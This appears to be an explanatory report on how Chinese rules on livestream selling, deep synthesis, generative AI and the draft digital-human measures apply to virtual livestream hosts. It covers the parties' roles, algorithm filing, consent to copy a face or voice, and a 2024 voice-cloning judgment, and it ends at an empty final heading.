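# China's rules on deep synthesis and virtual livestream hosts in practice

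## Virtual livestream hosts and the rules made for them

A virtual livestream host is a computer-generated human figure that presents goods in a live sales broadcast. Some run on software alone, while others copy the voice and movements of a hidden person. Virtual hosts are common in China, where live video accounts for a large part of online retail.

Chinese regulators first included virtual hosts in a rule in 2021 and have added to the rules in most years since. No single statute covers the subject, so a company that uses a virtual host has to follow separate rules on livestream selling, generative AI, the labelling of AI content, and "deep synthesis". Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The two main regulators are the Cyberspace Administration of China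 (CAC), which regulates internet content and data, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which, with its local bureaus, enforces the rules on advertising, competition and consumer protection.

### Livestream selling and who takes part

In a livestream sale, a host presents a product on camera and answers viewers' typed comments, while viewers order through a link on the same screen. These sales passed 4.5 trillion yuan (about US$644 billion) in China in 2024, according to Zhang (2026) in *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector*, a report for the business news service Yicai. They made up nearly a third of all online sales and 80 percent of the growth in online sales. The sales estimate comes from SAMR's research centre and counts gross merchandise value, which usually includes orders that buyers later cancel or return.

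Five parties can take part in a broadcast. The platform, such as Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok), JD.com or Tmall, provides the venue, matches buyers with sellers, or provides the publishing service. The room operator opens the sales room on a platform or its own website, and anyone who in fact runs a room for somebody else has the same duties. The livestream marketer is the natural person who presents the goods to the public. An agency, known in the trade as an MCN (multi-channel network), plans broadcasts for marketers, trains them and finds them work. The merchant is the business that sells the goods.

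The first four definitions are in Article 2 of *直播电商监督管理办法* (市场监管总局、国家网信办, 2025), the joint SAMR and CAC order on livestream e-commerce, called the Livestream Measures here. In *《直播电商监督管理办法》解析系列（中）*, 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, interpret "room operator" to cover those who run brand or influencer rooms, as well as sellers who have moved their followers into a chat group or private app to escape the platforms' rules. They interpret "marketer" to cover the co-hosts and guests who appear on camera as well as the star.

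One company often fills two of these roles. Zhang reports that rooms run by merchants themselves now account for more than half of the trade's sales value. Round-the-clock virtual hosts are best suited to these rooms.

A hypothetical but ordinary company can show how the roles fit together. A snack maker in Hangzhou sells 24 hours a day through its own livestream room on a large platform. An outside vendor built its virtual host by cloning the face and voice of one of the snack maker's employees, and the host uses a language model to answer viewers. The snack maker is both the merchant and the room operator, and it uses no agency. It also has no livestream marketer while the virtual host is on air, because the employee is not presenting and the host is not a natural person.

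The authorities wrote most livestream rules with human sellers in mind. *《直播电商监督管理办法》解析系列（上）* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) gives long-standing abuses as the background to the Livestream Measures: unlicensed sales of restricted goods, counterfeits, false promises of the lowest price on the internet, and invented sales numbers. Of the Measures' 69 articles, only Article 37 deals specifically with AI-generated human figures. Articles 17 and 34 mention AI as one way a seller might mislead people or impersonate someone.

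### How a virtual host works

Virtual livestream hosts differ mainly in what drives them. In a human-driven host, motion capture transfers a performer's movements to the figure in real time, and software maps the performer's voice onto it. In a software-driven host, a model generates speech and movement, or the figure follows logic that its makers set in advance. The lawyer 黄 adds in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers, that the figure may be flat or three-dimensional, and may copy a real person or a cartoon. 黄 rates a human-driven, interactive, three-dimensional copy of a real person as the combination with the most legal risk. The snack company's host differs from that only in being driven by software.

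To build a virtual host, the vendor films an employee and records her voice. One model learns to produce new speech that sounds like her, and another uses her image to generate video in which she appears to speak. *JoyStreamer* (2026), a research paper from JD.com's technology arm, describes a video model of this kind. Text instructions control the body movement and camera work, audio controls the lips, and the face has to stay recognisably the same over a long video. Models that follow audio well tend to follow text instructions badly, so the engineers trained theirs under two "teacher" models at once to teach it to match lips to speech while keeping the underlying video model's ability to follow text.

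Next, the company's staff or a language model working from the product sheet writes a script that covers the snacks one by one and then repeats. A speech model turns the script into speech in the cloned voice, and the video model generates the matching face.

Doing this live is harder than doing it in advance. Many video models work by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in repeated steps until a picture is left. These steps take time, and many such models could neither keep up with live speech nor stay coherent over a long broadcast. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from JD's technology arm, addresses both problems by generating the video in blocks, each continuing from the one before. Because a small error in one block can pass into the next and grow, the model uses extra noise-removing steps on the opening frames so that the sequence starts clean.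 With each new block, it also receives a deliberately noisy copy of the previous frames, which keeps the movement continuous. A change to how the model tracks its position in the video removes the limit on length. The model runs at 16 frames a second on a single graphics processor, which is choppier than film's 24 but enough for a talking head on a phone.

Answering viewers live adds more steps. When a viewer types "does this contain peanuts?", the software sends the comment to a language model, along with any product information the company has loaded. The language model writes a reply, the speech model voices it, and the video model moves the host's lips. The host can then return to its script. Other fields use similar systems. *PolyInterview* (2026), a system for practising job interviews, combines a language model with streaming speech recognition, speech synthesis and lip-synced video.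 It admits only five users at a time because each needs a separate video. A sales room puts less load on the system because one video stream serves every viewer.

Someone at the company can read the script before it goes out, but nobody reads the answer about peanuts until viewers have heard it. This difference affects almost every rule about what a host may claim. Technical faults can also mislead viewers. 黄 warns that badly matched lips or a long delay may affect how buyers judge what the host tells them about a product, and advises retailers to test lip accuracy, response speed and the handling of interruptions before they accept a vendor's work.

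### How many merchants use them, and why

The most detailed recent figures all come from JD.com's press office. In March 2026 it reported that more than 70,000 vendors were using its digital hosts (Yicai, 2026). By mid-October it had served more than 90,000 merchants since January, and merchants' broadcasts with digital hosts were up 340 percent from a year earlier, according to *京东：数字人JoyAvatar年内累计服务超9万商家* in Securities Times (证券时报). In November, after the 11.11 shopping festival, the merchant total was above 100,000.

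The main attraction of digital hosts is their low cost. JD puts it at a tenth of the cost of a human host, Yicai reports, and since December 2025 it has let all its merchants use the hosts free of charge. The second attraction is longer hours, as merchants put digital hosts on air between human shifts. JD counted more than 3.6 million orders through its digital hosts in the small hours during the 2026 festival, according to 中金在线's *JoyInside走入百万家庭生活，数字人链接10万商家生意* (2026), a promotional article on a finance site. The law professor 陈 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, adds that a digital figure costs little to train and that its owner can copy it as often as it likes, advantages that also apply outside retail.

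JD's digital hosts sold little per hour during the same festival. They were on air for more than 14 million hours and brought in more than 1.8 billion yuan, or roughly 130 yuan (under US$20) per hour. Hardly anyone could pay a human host out of that, but it is worthwhile when the host is free and there would otherwise be no broadcast. So digital hosts seem, for now, to fill hours that human hosts leave empty more than they replace good human hosts at peak times, though sales may vary widely around this average.

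A few high-profile virtual hosts have done well. A digital copy of the well-known livestream seller Luo Yonghao appeared alongside another digital copy on Baidu's platform, and the broadcast sold more than 55 million yuan of goods, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch. JD reported that viewers stayed an average of five minutes with five specially made hosts, who sold for Haier, Xiaomi and other brands on 11 November 2026. According to 中金在线, that is 650 percent above the usual level for digital hosts, which implies that viewers stay with an ordinary one for well under a minute.

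### The regulators and their instruments

SAMR and the CAC share supervision of livestream selling. Under Article 46 of the Livestream Measures, they must pass leads to each other, share information and confer on cases, and their local offices, from county level upwards, handle breaches in their own areas. Other ministries take part when a matter falls within their fields. Seven departments, including the police, tax and broadcasting authorities, jointly issued the first livestream marketing measures in 2021 (Conventus Law, 2021).

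The documents these bodies produce differ in legal force. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its standing committee passes, rank highest. The E-Commerce Law, the Advertising Law and the Consumer Protection Law all apply to livestream selling, whether the host is human or virtual. The State Council's administrative regulations rank next, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and regulators issue to carry out the laws. Departmental rules bind companies, and most of the AI instruments are departmental rules, including the Livestream Measures (SAMR and CAC Order No. 117).

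China's technical standards are mandatory if their code begins with "GB" alone and recommended if it begins with "GB/T". *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, therefore lists the standard on labelling AI content, GB 45438-2025, among the laws, and the standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, under guidance. Although the generative AI standard is only recommended, it explains how to file a service with the authorities, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

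Local guidelines carry even less weight. Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监管局) states in its guideline on livestream advertising, *深圳市网络直播营销中广告活动合规指引*, that the guideline is not mandatory. Local authorities also run their own schemes. In November 2026 a development zone in Beijing gave "identity cards", which no national rule requires, to the five JD hosts mentioned above. According to 快科技's *全国首个拥有“身份证”的数字人组合！京东5位AI主播明晚正式开播* (2026), the zone records each host's name and facial features in an official file and links the host to the company that operates it.

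Special campaigns are enforcement drives lasting a few months, which the CAC leads, usually under the name Qinglang ("clear and bright"). They direct officials' attention to breaches of duties that companies already have, and create no new ones.

### The rules in order of date

The table lists the instruments most relevant to virtual hosts. The dates for the AI rules come from DLA Piper and another Han Kun survey, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

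| In force since | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2021 | Livestream marketing measures (trial) | Platforms must label virtual figures conspicuously; operators need a person's consent to use his or her likeness or voice for one |
| June 2022 | Code of conduct for online hosts | Lists forbidden conduct for human hosts and extends the list to AI-synthesised ones |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Duties for those who offer, supply or use synthesis technology; labels where content could confuse the public |
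| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI Measures | Services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public: training data, content, filing |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling Measures and Labelling Standard | Visible labels for viewers and hidden labels in file data; checks by platforms |
| 1 February 2026 | Livestream Measures | The whole livestream trade; the room operator must keep reminding viewers that an AI-generated figure is one |
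| 15 July 2026 | Humanlike Interaction Measures | AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction |
| Draft of 3 April 2026 | Draft Digital Human Measures | A permanent "digital human" notice on screen; the figure's deletion if the person it copies withdraws consent |

The 2021 livestreaming marketing measures already covered figures made by AI, virtual reality or speech synthesis, but they made the platform responsible for labelling them, whereas Article 37 of the Livestream Measures now gives that duty to the room operator. The Livestream Measures do not repeal the 2021 measures, which the legal database China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for Livestreaming Marketing (for Trial Implementation)* (2021) lists as valid. The database classes the 2021 measures as a departmental rule, but in an official list, 福建省市场监管局's *网络直播营销活动涉及的主要法律法规、行业规范参考清单*, they carry an ordinary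 document number, while SAMR's rules carry the number of a ministerial order. This matters because under Chinese law a document below the rank of a rule cannot create its own penalties.

The 2022 code, issued by the broadcasting regulator and the Ministry of Culture and Tourism, concerns behaviour more than technology. For example, hosts who speak on medicine, finance, law or education need the matching professional qualification. The code also covers AI-synthesised hosts, but it does not explain how its rules apply to hosts that cannot hold a qualification.

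The Humanlike Interaction Measures target AI companions and virtual partners, and 解 and colleagues read them as leaving out ordinary customer-service software. But the Measures also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, as 郭 (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* on the day they took effect. A virtual host that flatters lonely viewers while selling them snacks might come close to breaking this rule.

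The Draft Digital Human Measures would be the first rules written specifically for virtual figures. They would cover any virtual figure that simulates human appearance, not only hosts that sell, whether a person or a computer controls it. The CAC took comments until 6 May 2026. The draft is not binding until it takes effect, and in August 陈 was still urging the authorities to bring it into effect soon.

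## Working out which rules apply and who is responsible

A company that plans to use a virtual host can work out its obligations by asking first about the host and then about the businesses behind it. Several sets of rules usually apply at once, because they variously depend on the technology, the sale, the audience, or the model that writes the host's answers. The company may also have a different role under each set of rules.

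### Questions about the figure

The company should first ask whether the figure is synthetic, because that decides whether the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply. Article 23 of these rules, formally the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), lists the technologies they cover, including text-to-speech, voice conversion, question-and-answer dialogue, the generation or replacement of faces, and the three-dimensional reconstruction of digital characters. A digital clone of an employee that answers viewers uses at least three of these.

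The Deep Synthesis Provisions divide the parties into providers, who offer a synthesis service; technical supporters, who supply the technology behind it; and users, who make or publish content with it. Providers and technical supporters have most of the duties and are the only parties named in Article 22, the penalty clause. Users must not make illegal content or remove labels. A business that only rented a virtual host would therefore risk little under these provisions alone beyond losing its account, since Article 10 requires the provider to warn, restrict or suspend users who break the rules.

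The Livestream Measures apply to anyone who sells goods or services through live video, live audio or a mixture of the two. They put the main duties on the room operator, the business that uses the host. They do not apply to a virtual figure that only greets visitors on a company's website. Article 35 of the Measures generally treats clips that a seller cuts from a broadcast and posts to promote goods as commercial advertising, so the Advertising Law applies to them.

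Article 37, the provision on AI, concerns AI-generated "images and videos" of people, so it seems not to cover an audio-only sales stream with a cloned voice, even though such a stream is livestream e-commerce under Article 2. The Deep Synthesis Provisions partly fill this small gap. Their Article 17 requires the provider of a voice-imitation service to label the result if it could confuse the public.

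Which rules apply also depends on whether the public in China can use the service. According to *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, the Draft Digital Human Measures would cover internet information services provided to the public within China through digital virtual humans. A digital human that a company uses only to train its own staff would fall outside that scope. Whether the Livestream Measures apply depends instead on where the selling takes place. A sales room in Hangzhou that broadcast only to viewers in Singapore would probably come under the Livestream Measures but not the draft.

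黄 distinguishes a retailer that uses a digital human to present its own products in its own app from one that lets the public make or publish digital humans. The second may be running a commercial information service, for which it may need a telecoms licence.

If a virtual host uses a language model to answer viewers, the Generative AI Measures apply, and they may also apply to the models that generate its voice and video. These Measures bind whoever provides the generative service to the public, which in a sales room is usually the vendor or the company that runs the model. A vendor that sells only to businesses may still be bound, since 黄 counts services to business customers as services to the public. The Humanlike Interaction Measures seldom apply, because they require sustained emotional interaction, which a one-off exchange with a service bot lacks (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

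The next step is to identify each business's role. The business that built the digital host is a provider or technical supporter under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The one that controls the host during a sale is normally the room operator. The one that carries the broadcast to viewers is the platform, which has to check its sellers and act against deception. One company may have several of these roles. JD.com, for example, is both provider and platform when it gives free digital hosts to merchants on its own marketplace.

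### Why the room operator answers for the host

Article 2 of the Livestream Measures allows only a natural person to be a livestream marketer, so under the Measures a virtual host cannot owe a duty or be fined.

Many of the duties in the Measures assume a human seller. Before each broadcast, the room operator must send the platform the marketer's verified identity. The platform must train marketers every year, keep checking their identities, and report their details to the provincial market regulator each January and July. Under Article 31, the operator must correct a marketer's slips of the tongue on the spot and keep a record. As worded, none of these duties applies to software. Under Article 30, the operator must still review what the room will show and explain before a broadcast. It must also manage the room's interactive content in real time, but no article expressly requires it to interrupt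 a virtual host that has just told a viewer something false.

Under the second paragraph of Article 37, if the use of an AI-generated figure in livestream selling breaks a law, regulation or rule, the room operator who "manages or uses" the figure is responsible. The equivalent provision for human sellers, Article 63, makes the employer responsible for a marketer's false claims or illegal sales in the course of the job, unless evidence shows that the conduct had nothing to do with the job. Article 37 has no such exception, and a virtual host has no private activities that a company could cite to avoid responsibility.

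However, the paragraph only names the responsible party. The conditions for liability and the penalty come from whichever law the host has broken. The paragraph also yields to any other law, regulation or rule that provides otherwise, so the vendor keeps its own duties under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. 李 and colleagues write that AI can cut a seller's costs without removing the seller's responsibility.

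The case for holding the room operator responsible is that it picks the products, approves the script, decides whether a language model may answer at all, and can end the broadcast. A viewer who wants redress also needs a party with a name and an address, which the room must display anyway. The case against is that an operator such as a snack company cannot inspect a vendor's model and may not know why it gave a wrong answer about peanuts. The rule makes most sense if the operator can recover some of the cost from the vendor, which requires a good contract. 黄 advises retailers to set out in the contract who adds the labels, who takes the virtual host down in an emergency, who helps retrieve the logs, and what the vendor pays if it fails.

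### Agents and vendors

Many brands hire an agency to run their livestream rooms, and the agency must also carry out the room operator's duties. The word "also" in Article 2 suggests that the brand whose account the agency uses keeps its own duties, and that neither can avoid responsibility by pointing to the other.

It is unclear how the two then share a penalty. 李 and colleagues describe a brand that hires a contractor, which passes the scripts, the hosts and the supply chain to different subcontractors. If a false claim goes out, the Measures do not settle whether the contractor answers for the subcontractor, or how the business that voiced the claim shares responsibility with the others. The Measures also do not cover what happens when the brand overrules an agency that wanted to be careful. 李 and colleagues also ask whether regulators will use the contract or real control to decide who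 "actually runs" a room, and expect enforcement cases or official guidance to answer this. The word "actually" favours real control, since a test based on the contract would let the parties choose who was liable.

The vendor of a virtual host is harder to classify. The Livestream Measures regulate agencies that give livestream marketers planning, training, brokerage or technical support. A vendor gives technical support to a room operator, not a marketer, so it seems to fall outside this definition. But if its staff run the room overnight, choosing the scripts and adjusting the answers, it is probably a room operator itself. If it also supplies part of what a platform supplies, such as the publishing service, Article 24 gives it the matching platform duties.

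Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a vendor's role depends on how it delivers the product. A vendor whose website turns a customer's script into a talking figure is a provider, because it offers a synthesis service. A vendor that only licenses an engine for another company to build into its own service is a technical supporter. Both must keep their training data secure and prompt the customer to get separate consent from anyone whose face or voice the customer edits, meaning consent to that particular use and not just to general terms.

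### The Draft Digital Human Measures

The CAC's draft would add another set of roles. Its five chapters and 27 articles cover general provisions, the protection of rights, standards of service, supervision and liability, and supplementary matters, according to the state radio channel 中国之声 (2026) in *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. The CAC had not issued a final version when 陈 wrote about the draft in August 2026.

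It defines a digital virtual human as a figure that exists in a non-physical world, is made with graphics, digital image processing or AI, and is driven by a real person or a computer. The figure must also simulate human appearance and have features such as voice, behaviour, the ability to interact, or personality. The official English-language report *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) joins these last features with "and", but the Chinese text has "or", so a silent figure that only moves would qualify. The definition does not require AI, so a figure that an artist draws with ordinary graphics software and a performer moves would also count.

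The draft defines providers, technical supporters and users much as the Deep Synthesis Provisions do, and adds duties for the platforms that distribute the content. The duties fall into five categories.

- **People's rights.** Anyone who uses a person's sensitive personal information, such as face or voice data, to build a figure needs that person's separate consent, after an explanation that is complete and easy to understand. If the person withdraws consent, the figure must go. 段 and colleagues note that the draft also covers the dead, and extends protection to pen names, stage names and online names that the public knows. It forbids mocking or defacing a person's likeness.
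- **Conduct.** False promotion, malicious inducement to consume and telecoms fraud are all banned, as is using a figure to get past face or voice checks. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners.
- **Running the service.** Providers and users must watch for risks, plan for emergencies, combine software with human review, and keep logs. They must also use data from lawful sources. Providers, users and platforms must all keep a "digital human" notice on screen throughout.
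- **Filing.** Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the CAC, and technical supporters must do likewise. 黄 warns that local CAC offices apply this test loosely, which means they catch more companies than the words suggest.
- **Sanctions.** Officials would start with a warning, public criticism or an order to put things right. If the offender refuses, or the case is serious, they could suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000) where a breach endangers life or health and does harm.

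The figures for fines come from CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by a partner at the law firm AnJie Broad. They would probably not be the upper limit, because heavier penalties under other laws could still apply, according to a guide for advertisers on the legal site Mondaq.

Lawyers disagree about how well the draft divides responsibility. 陈 praises it for giving each party in the chain its own task, and reads it as making whoever actually controls a figure ultimately responsible. CTILS objects that the duties of providers, technical supporters and users are broadly similar in practice, though a company that supplies only infrastructure has far less influence over content than one that deals with the public. It also asks for lighter duties for small platforms, as in the European Union's Digital Services Act,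 which puts the heaviest duties on the largest services. It worries that the draft's emergency suspensions may conflict with the Civil Code, under which a platform passes a complaint on to the person accused and does not have to act on the basis of the complaint alone.

The articles mostly support CTILS's view that providers and users have similar duties. Both must label, monitor, keep logs and handle data lawfully. Providers must also file, sign agreements with their users and technical supporters, and run a complaints channel. The overlap may be deliberate. The law professor 虞浔 told 中国之声 that any ordinary user can now create and publish a digital human, so responsibility can no longer rest mainly with a few large companies.

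It is also unclear who counts as a provider. 黄 expects a brand to be a user most of the time, and a provider only if it offers a service for making or publishing figures. CTILS counts businesses that deploy virtual customer-service staff as providers. A snack company whose host answers questions is a user on 黄's reading and arguably a provider on CTILS's, so it might have to ask whether it needs its own filing. 黄's reading fits the text better, because the draft defines a user as someone who uses a digital human service to produce or publish information, which describes a brand with a rented host. If every such brand were a provider, few businesses would be users.

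### The snack company's host, party by party

If the hypothetical Hangzhou snack company's vendor runs the software on its own servers and rents the language model from another company, the parties' positions are as follows.

| Party | Role now | Main duties now | Role if the draft takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack company | Merchant and room operator; user of a deep synthesis service | Keep telling viewers that the host is AI-generated; review content before broadcast; obtain the employee's consent; answer for the host's breaches | User, or provider on the wider reading |
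| Vendor | Provider of a deep synthesis service | Verify the customer's identity; review inputs and results; assess the security of its face and voice tools; prompt the customer to get consent | Provider |
| Language-model company | Provider of a generative AI service; probably also a technical supporter | Meet the Generative AI Measures' rules on training data, content and filing | Technical supporter |
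| Platform | Livestream platform | Verify the room operator; act against deceptive use of AI; keep transaction records | Platform, with a duty to show the "digital human" notice |
| Employee | The person whom the host copies | None while she is off air | Person whose withdrawal of consent ends the host |
| Virtual host | None | None | None |

The snack company has the lightest duties under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, where it is only a user, but the heaviest under the Livestream Measures. A lawyer who checked only the AI rules would miss most of the company's duties.

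The table would change if the vendor also offered to manage the room at night. The vendor would then probably be a second room operator, and the phrase "manages or uses" in Article 37 could cover both companies, because the vendor manages the figure and the snack company uses it to sell. The snack company should therefore settle who may change the script overnight, and record each change.

### A performer behind the figure

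If the snack company drops the software and hires a performer to drive the cloned employee's figure by motion capture, the draft clearly covers the figure, because its definition includes figures driven by a real person. It is less clear whether the rules in force cover it.

The first uncertainty is whether the performer is a livestream marketer. She is a natural person, and she promotes snacks to the public in real time, choosing her own words. But Article 2 refers to someone who does so "directly", and viewers never see her. The co-hosts and guests whom 李 and colleagues count as marketers all appear on camera.

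She probably counts as a marketer. The identity rules exist so that regulators can trace whoever made a claim and platforms can keep banned sellers off the air. If the rules did not cover her, a banned seller could return behind someone else's face. If she is a marketer, the snack company must send the platform her details before each broadcast, and the platform must train her. Because the face on the screen belongs to another person, the platform must also verify her identity by some means other than the video.

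The second uncertainty concerns Article 37, which covers figures that a room operator generates with "AI and other technologies". If a model generates the employee's face over the performer's movements, the article plainly applies. If the company uses conventional computer graphics without AI, the article covers the figure only through the words "other technologies", and the notice that viewers should see would be untrue if it said that AI generated the host. The draft's term "digital human" would avoid this problem because it is accurate in either case.

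The company gains little by arguing that the performer is not a marketer. It is responsible for her false claims under Article 63 if she is one, and under Article 37 if only the virtual figure counts in law. The classification matters more for the performer, because Articles 33, 34 and 36, on illegal goods, false claims and attacks on competitors, apply to marketers as well as room operators.

Removing the language model removes the clearest reason to apply the Generative AI Measures. The Deep Synthesis Provisions still apply if the vendor's software converts her voice or replaces her face, because Article 23 lists both techniques.

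### A cartoon host

In the other variation, the snack company keeps the software but replaces the employee's likeness with a cartoon girl its designers drew from scratch. The Deep Synthesis Provisions still apply. In *虚拟数字人系列之六*, 段, 徐 and 王 (2022) matched each part of a virtual human to the techniques listed in an early draft of those provisions, and they put figures with no real model in the same scheme as copies of real people. The draft on digital humans probably applies too, as long as the girl simulates human appearance.

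The main change is that the company needs no one's consent to use an invented face. If the girl speaks in the employee's cloned voice, however, the company still needs the employee's consent for that. Tang reports that the draft forbids anyone to use a digital human with the identifiable traits of a specific person without that person's consent, so a cartoon that viewers recognise as a famous singer would need the singer's consent even if an artist drew it.

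If the designers choose a talking peanut with arms and eyes, the host becomes harder to classify. A peanut does not obviously "simulate human appearance", as the draft requires, even if it has a warm voice and a personality. Article 37 uses the word 人物, which can mean a person or a character in a story, and an official could read it either way. The selling rules do not depend on that word, so the company would still be the room operator and be responsible under Article 34 for false claims about its snacks. The Deep Synthesis Provisions would also cover the peanut's synthetic voice and automatic answers.

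## Filing the technology and getting consent for a face and voice

Before a virtual host goes on air, the companies that supply its technology must register that technology with the authorities. The company using the host must get consent from anyone whose face or voice the host copies. These duties are separate, so a vendor with registered software can still supply a face copied without consent.

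### Filing the algorithm

Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires a provider to file its algorithm with the CAC if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the English wording of *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Technical supporters must file as well. CAC rules from 2018 apply the quoted phrase to services that give the public a channel to express opinions, and name livestreaming as an example. The filing requirement has no minimum size, whereas the Humanlike Interaction Measures can require a security assessment when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, as 解 and colleagues note. A vendor of virtual hosts should therefore expect to file, however small it is. A merchant that only uses the host does not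 file under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules refers companies to the filing procedure in the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company files through an online system within ten working days of starting its service. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm and the text it proposes to make public. If the documents are complete, officials must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, officials must refuse the filing and explain why within the same period. The company has ten working days to report later changes and 20 to cancel the filing after it closes the service.

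The CAC publishes deep synthesis filings in batches. The first, in June 2023, contained 41 algorithms. Each entry lists the algorithm's name, the company, the product, the main use, the filing number, and whether the company filed as a provider or as a technical supporter. Because companies file each algorithm separately, a vendor may need different numbers for the software that makes the face and the voice. The vendor must display its filing number on its website or app, with a link to the public entry.

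### Security assessments

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require two kinds of security assessment. Article 15 applies to any provider or technical supporter whose tools generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, which includes every vendor that clones a person's face or voice. The vendor may do this assessment itself or hire a professional body. Article 20 applies to providers that launch a new product or function able to shape public opinion. Under the 2018 rules, a company submits the Article 20 assessment report to the CAC's local office and the police before launch. It may file its algorithm shortly after the service starts.

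If officials later find a serious security risk, Article 21 lets them ask a vendor to suspend new user registrations or other services until it fixes the problem. For a merchant, the main practical danger of choosing a careless vendor is that the merchant's virtual host may go offline in the middle of a sales season.

### Filing or registering the language model

The Generative AI Measures add another procedure for the model that answers viewers. A company that offers the public its own generative model, and whose service can shape public opinion, applies to the CAC's provincial office. The application includes a security assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials test the model before they approve it. The Measures set no deadline for their decision, so a vendor cannot promise a launch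 date while an application is pending.

Companies that build a product on another company's filed model go through a lighter procedure called registration. They register with the local CAC office and must show users the underlying model's name and filing number. Most vendors of virtual hosts probably belong in this group, because they have little reason to train their own language model. 解 and colleagues point out that the Measures exempt services that a company develops and uses only internally, so a vendor can test a host in its office before registering.

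By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed generative AI services, 238 of them added that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications. Officials have added to both lists since.

### What a merchant should ask a vendor for

According to 黄, a retailer that sells through Douyin or another large platform can rely to some extent on the platform's licences, but one that puts a virtual host in its own app must look at its own website registration, algorithm filing and network-security grading. In both cases, 黄 advises retailers to check the vendor's documents before signing.

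| Document | What to compare | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing numbers | The company, role and product in the public entry against the contract | That the person whom the host copies has consented |
| Model filing or registration | The model's name against the one that will answer viewers | That its answers about a product are true |
| Security assessment of the face and voice tools | Its date and software version, and who carried it out | That an outsider has examined the tools |
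| Telecoms licence and network-security grading | The licensed company and service against the vendor's | Anything about what the host will say |

An algorithm filing number is easy to mistake for a certificate of quality. Officials must issue one when the documents are complete, so it mainly shows that the company has described its algorithm to the authorities. Model filing does involve testing, but mostly for illegal, discriminatory or infringing output. A model can pass and still give viewers false product information, such as that a biscuit containing peanuts is peanut-free.

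A vendor may also change its model after the merchant has checked it. 黄 recommends a contract term requiring the vendor to keep every filing and licence valid for as long as the service runs. The term should also cover model changes, since the merchant will otherwise learn of them only when the answers change.

### Consent to copy a person

Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires vendors to prompt for separate consent, but the customer must notify the person and obtain that consent. For the snack company's host, the customer is the employee's employer. 解 and colleagues advise vendors to build a separate consent window into the software. A click in that window is weak evidence of the employee's consent if a colleague in the marketing department made it, so the employer also needs the employee's signature.

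The duty to get consent rests on the Personal Information Protection Law, which treats biometric data as sensitive. Before collecting such data, a company must identify itself to the person and explain why it needs the data, what it will do with them, how long it will keep them, and how the processing may affect her. It must also assess the risks and keep the assessment for three years. Her consent must be voluntary, and she can withdraw it at any time, though withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. An employer may process some staff data without consent where it needs them to manage its workforce, but selling products with an employee's cloned face is hard to describe as personnel management.

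The Civil Code also gives the employee, like everyone else, a right in her likeness, meaning an external image by which others can recognise her. It forbids anyone to make, use or publish that image without her consent unless the law provides otherwise. Article 1019 also forbids forging a likeness by technical means, and Article 1023 extends the rules on likeness to voices. A company that kept the employee's biometric data secure could still infringe her right by showing the host without her consent, so one consent form should cover both laws by name.

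### The 2024 voice-cloning judgment

Chinese courts first ruled on a cloned voice on 23 April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had found an AI version of her voice on sale as "Moxiaoxuan" in the app "Moyingongfang", according to SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*. She sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court, asking for an apology, compensation and an end to the sales.

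Yin had recorded her voice for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software developer without her permission. The developer trained a speech product on them and sold it. Several defendants denied responsibility. According to SLW, an American law firm, the developer argued that it had authorisation for the recordings and that nobody could link the product to Yin's personality. A cloud company said it only supplied a platform, and another technology company said it neither made nor used the voice and knew of no infringement.

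The court held that a synthetic voice is identifiable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can associate it with a particular person through its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style, according to Akin's *China's First Voice-Cloning Infringement Judgment* (2024). It found that people could recognise Yin's voice in the product. The media company had rights in the recordings, but the right to use a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice.

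China Daily reported that the media company and the developer had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan (about US$34,500), while the other defendants paid no damages because they had used the product without knowing of the infringement. Neither side appealed, so the ruling became final, according to CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024).

The outcome offers merchants only limited reassurance. The unknowing buyers did not have to pay damages, but they could no longer safely use the voice they had bought.

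### The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026

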